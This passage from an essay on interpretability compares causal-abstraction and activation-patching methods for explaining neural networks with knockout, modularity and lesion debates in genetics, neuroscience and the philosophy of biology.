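2. Run it on a *base* input, but hold that variable at the recorded value.
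3. Read the output.

Activation patching swaps an activation from one run of a network into another run. Geiger and colleagues add a second step, in which the researcher makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm the network is proposed to implement and checks whether the two outputs match.

Their example is a task with four shapes in two pairs. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, whether the second does, and then whether those two results agree. It answers "no" to (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), where only the first pair matches, and "no" to (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), where only the second does. If we run the algorithm on the first input, the base, but copy in the first-pair result from the second input, it has two pairs that don't match and answers "yes". The swap is a demanding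 test because neither input gives that answer by itself.

Two toy networks show what this adds to a knockout. In both, *s* is +1 if the second pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and a positive final score means "yes". Each has one neuron that responds to the first pair:

Network A: d = 1 if the first pair differs, otherwise 0; score = s(1 − 2d)

Network B: c = −2s if the first pair differs, otherwise 0; score = s + c

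The two networks give the same score on every input. They also give the same score on every input when the neuron is at zero, because both scores then equal *s*. Only the swap separates them:

| Neuron on the base input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | −1 (no) | −1 (no) |
| Set to zero | −1 (no) | −1 (no) |
| Copied from the source | +1 (yes) | −3 (no) |

The neuron in Network A records whether the first pair differs, as the algorithm requires, while the one in Network B holds a correction that already depends on the second pair. Zeroing the neuron on other inputs would show that it matters in both networks but could not reveal this difference.

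*Causal abstraction* is the general version of the match. The researcher first proposes an alignment, which assigns some part of the network to each variable in the algorithm and gives a way to translate that part's activity into the variable's values. Parts with no counterpart drop out. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention in the chosen set,

translation of (network after the intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

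Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to carry out the shapes algorithm. With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. This gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for changing one intermediate variable, and 81³ = 531,441 for changing both from separate sources. The equation held in every case. For a network trained on the task, they report that they could not tell from its weights whether it used this algorithm, but that a search found a rotation of its activations under which the algorithm fitted.

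### Choices that the test leaves open

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Network B scores 19/27, or about 70%, when the researcher tests every combination of base and source. It scores 100% when every source has the same second pair as the base, because the copied correction then always has the right sign. Researchers often have good reasons to prefer prompts that differ in one detail, but here such prompts would give a wrong explanation a perfect score.

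The choice of unit is harder. In the toy networks the relevant neuron was given, but in a real network researchers have to find it. In *distributed alignment search*, they train a rotation of the activations to find directions that behave like the algorithm's variables. Success is weaker evidence when the search has more freedom. Liu and Chen cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a flexible enough translation can align any network with any algorithm. Grant and colleagues also cite this result and think it raises doubts about what non-linear interventions show.

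Restricting the search to simple rotations doesn't remove the risk. Liu and Chen ran this restricted search on models with planted pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. Those hidden pathways produced most of the effect in 81–100% of the search's successes on the pronoun task. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%.

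A translation also determines how finely to divide a variable's values. Geiger and colleagues borrow a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecks because a target is crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. An account of a neuron can likewise be too fine-grained as well as too coarse.

In the graded version of causal abstraction, the summary measure depends on which interventions the researcher chooses to sample, how they measure the distance between two outcomes, and how they combine the distances into one number. Averaging the distances would give Network B a respectable score, while using the worst case would count it as a complete failure. Geneticists also choose which traits to measure and under what conditions, but the precision of each run on a network makes it easier to forget that the final figure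 depends on similar choices.

### Whether the remaining parts keep the same rules

Researchers who infer what a part normally does by changing it usually also have to assume that the rest of the system keeps working by the same rules. The philosopher James Woodward calls this *modularity*. In *Mechanistic Explanation* (2013), he explains that an account of a system is modular to the extent that someone can disrupt the causal relationships in one part without changing those elsewhere.

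One of his examples is a Rube Goldberg machine in which a falling golf ball pulls a string, the string releases a toy bus, and the bus rolls down a ramp and hits a rubber ball. Cutting the string stops every later step, but the machine is still modular. Modularity requires only that the bus still hits the ball in the usual way if someone pushes it down the ramp by hand. It doesn't require effects to add up. A match lights only if there is oxygen, but once lit, it can start a fire in the same way however it was lit.

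For Woodward, modularity comes in degrees, holds for some changes and not for others, and is a property of a description of a system rather than of the system itself. Biologists depend on modularity when they infer how genes are connected from experiments that disturb them. One group mapped the gene network of the sea urchin embryo by disturbing genes and recording which others changed. If each disturbance had also rewired the rest of the network, the map would have described damaged embryos rather than normal development.

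The philosopher Sandra Mitchell argues that something like this does happen. Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*, reconstructs her argument from work published in 2008 and 2009:

1. Up to 30% of knockouts have little or no visible effect.
2. A spare copy of the gene explains some of these cases. If an animal still looks normal after researchers remove every copy, its gene network may have reorganised.
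3. The remaining genes then interact differently from how they did before.
4. So how one gene behaves depends on whether another is present, and modularity fails.

Boone replies partly by questioning the figures. Other estimates of the share are 10–15%, and some of those mice may have defects that nobody has noticed. Mice without a certain hormone receptor passed a long series of tests. Researchers then made them swim for three minutes, to measure something unrelated, and saw that they took longer than normal mice to dry. A German clinic that examines mutant mice by standard methods found new traits in 95% of the first 80 or so strains it tested.

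Better testing might reduce the number of puzzling knockouts, but one case of real reorganisation would be enough for Mitchell's argument. Boone's more important reply is that the other causal relationships still hold straight after an injury and change only as a consequence of it. A spider that loses a leg, for example, walks badly at first because its other legs still move in patterns suited to eight. It recovers later, as feedback adjusts those patterns.

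Woodward (2021), in *Causation and Mechanisms in Biology*, also distinguishes failures of modularity from redundancy and causal cycles. A spare gene that takes over can still follow the same rule as before. But in his 2013 paper, Woodward accepts that modularity would fail in a hypothetical network discussed by Mitchell, where knocking out a gene removes some links between other genes and creates new ones.

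Boone's reply works well for experiments that measure an effect immediately, but less well for a classical knockout, because the animal has had its whole development to adjust. Mitchell's warning still applies to those animals, even if her larger conclusion that biology needs new theories of causation doesn't follow.

Transcriptional adaptation is a different problem, because decaying RNA triggers it whether or not the cell lacks the protein. Woodward counts a manipulation as a proper intervention only if it affects the outcome solely through the variable it targets. A mutation that triggers transcriptional adaptation does not meet this standard as an intervention on the protein, and it provides little evidence about whether the cell's other rules have changed.

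In a network with fixed weights, modularity holds exactly at the level of the weights. Changing one part, however drastically, does not change how the other parts compute their outputs from their inputs. This is true even of self-repair, in which later parts compensate for the change by applying the same rules to new inputs.

But researchers seldom explain a network one weight at a time, and their higher-level descriptions have no such guarantee. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, x − 10), and x never exceeds 8 on ordinary text. A circuit diagram would reasonably leave the neuron out. A patch that raises x to 12 activates it, and the diagram is then wrong although no weight has changed. Grant and colleagues' pernicious cases are like this.

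Attribution graphs can also fail because their edges depend on where the attention heads attended on the original prompt. In the real model, ablating one feature can shift that attention and so change the edges between other features, much as Mitchell says gene networks rewire themselves after a single removal. Freezing the attention patterns prevents this, but only in the replacement model. Woodward makes a similar point about the brain, which might be far from modular when described in terms of judgement and emotion but more modular when described neuron by neuron.

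### What the songbirds lost

Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's *causal relevance* (whether changing it changes the behaviour) from its *causal role* (the operation it performs). The neurons in Networks A and B are equally relevant by the zeroing test but have different roles.

Their biological example comes from zebra finches, whose males learn a courtship song. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied Nif, a brain region that sends signals to another region, HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. When they silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into something like the babbling of young finches. The same dose just above Nif had no such effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

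In five birds, the researchers instead destroyed Nif permanently. When these birds first sang again, two days later, their songs were much as they had been before. They had not sung in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the song through practice.

To find out what happened in those two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds where the procedure worked, HVC's activity fell sharply and some of the first songs were badly degraded. Both recovered over the following days. The researchers suggest that HVC had lost a source of excitation and that its neurons gradually became easier to activate. A computer model of this process reproduced the recovery, so the explanation could work, but it may not be what happened in the birds. The researchers also found the same discrepancy between silencing and destroying motor cortex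 in rats that had learned to press a lever with precise timing.

Sudden loss of the zebrafish gene *egfl7* had severe effects and permanent loss had mild ones, the same pattern as in the finches. But the biologists drew nearly opposite lessons. In the fish, the mild result was misleading, because other proteins had apparently compensated for the missing Egfl7. In the finches, the severe result was misleading, because HVC could still produce the song and had only lost some of its input. Which result to trust depends on what the missing part supplied, not on the timing of its removal.

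Mean ablation would help an interpretability researcher investigate this, because it removes a component's variation but keeps its average level. The equivalent for the finches would be to silence Nif and immediately give HVC steady artificial excitation. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the hypothesized operation in advance and working out which later quantities should change, when, and which should stay the same.

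### What a part is for

Biologists often go further and say what a part is *for*. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. On one common account, it is for pumping because pumping helped the animal's ancestors survive, which is why animals still have hearts. The sound did not help them survive, so it is not a function of the heart. Function in this sense depends on history, which raises the question of whether training gives a network the right kind of history.

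In its simplest form, training changes each weight *w* by

change in w = −η × (∂loss/∂w)

where η is a small step size and the fraction measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in that weight. Weights therefore change because of their effects on the network's predictions. If copying names reduced the loss, training would have strengthened the weights that made a head copy names, and this would be part of the reason why the head does so now. Researchers can even check. Saved copies of the network would show whether the copying helped while the head was forming, and a second network trained on texts without repeated names would show whether such a head forms anyway. Biologists rarely have so good a record of a trait's evolution.

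The main objection is that natural selection works on populations, in which some variants leave more offspring than others, whereas ordinary training changes a single network with no rivals or offspring. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, acknowledge major differences between nervous systems that evolved over millions of years and networks that engineers designed. How much the objection matters depends on whether function requires reproduction or only a history in which a part's effects helped to preserve it.

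Training also lowers the loss over a wide variety of texts at once, so a head that copies names in stories and variable names in code may not be *for* either task in particular. Some effects will be by-products, as the heart's sound is a by-product of pumping blood.

The distinction matters in practice for the "backup heads" in GPT-2 small, because the word "backup" suggests a function. If dropout often removes parts of a network during training, heads that stand in for the missing parts lower the loss, and the name is fair. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout. Unless components were disabled in some other way during training, training can't have favoured the ability to compensate for missing layers. The compensation would then be a by-product of something else the layers do.

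Learning within one animal may be a closer parallel to network training than evolution is. *The Mind is not (just) a System of Selected Modules* argues that the adult mind's specialised mechanisms emerge during development, as an infant's less specialised structures interact with genes and the environment. Some of the resulting competences were "not directly selected for". A finch's particular song is one example. Saying that an attention head *learned* to copy names is a weaker claim than saying that it was selected for copying them, and it is probably enough for most purposes.

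### The case for neuroscience instead

If learning is the better parallel, the brain may be a better comparison than the genome. Many of the precedents that interpretability researchers cite are studies of brain lesions or silenced neurons. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that neuroscientists have spent decades on the same problem of explaining how many interacting units produce behaviour.

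Zhonghao He and colleagues recommend the three levels of analysis proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. For a cash register, the first level is the task it performs, which is addition. The second is its method, which is to represent numbers as decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying as needed. The third is the physical machinery, such as gears or silicon. They think interpretability research has concentrated on the third level and neglected the first. Marr's levels suit the indirect-object circuit better than they suit a gene for eye pigment, because the circuit has an input, an answer and a procedure in between.

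Neuroscience has not solved the problem either. A complete map of the connections between a worm's neurons was not enough to explain its behaviour, as He and colleagues mention. The Transmitter's *Trading places* warns that machine-learning researchers who borrow neuroscientists' tools also inherit the tools' limitations. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Interventions can also lead researchers to attribute a behaviour to the wrong part of a network.

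Genetics has an advantage in its theory of interactions. Yeast geneticists have a rule for what to expect when two genes are missing, a measure of how far each result departs from it, and results for millions of pairs. Neuroscientists also combine interventions. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a brain region that helps mice prepare a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the region in one half of the brain, its normal activity quickly returned afterwards. When they silenced it in both halves, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse had to move. Each half could apparently restore the other. But this experiment tested a single pair that anatomy had already suggested, whereas the yeast data included relationships nobody had thought to look for. The yeast data cover only pairs, so genetics still faces exponential growth in the number of larger combinations.

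Neuroscience therefore seems to be the closer comparison for how a network processes an input, and genetics the better guide to removing parts in combination. Millière and Buckner list gene knockouts alongside brain stimulation and drugs that target particular receptors, since each is a way to alter one part of a mechanism and learn what it contributes. Someone ablating every pair of heads in GPT-2 small could score the results the way yeast geneticists score pairs of gene deletions. The finch results are a reason to then check whether the largest effects persist when the heads' outputs are replaced with something less disruptive than zeros.
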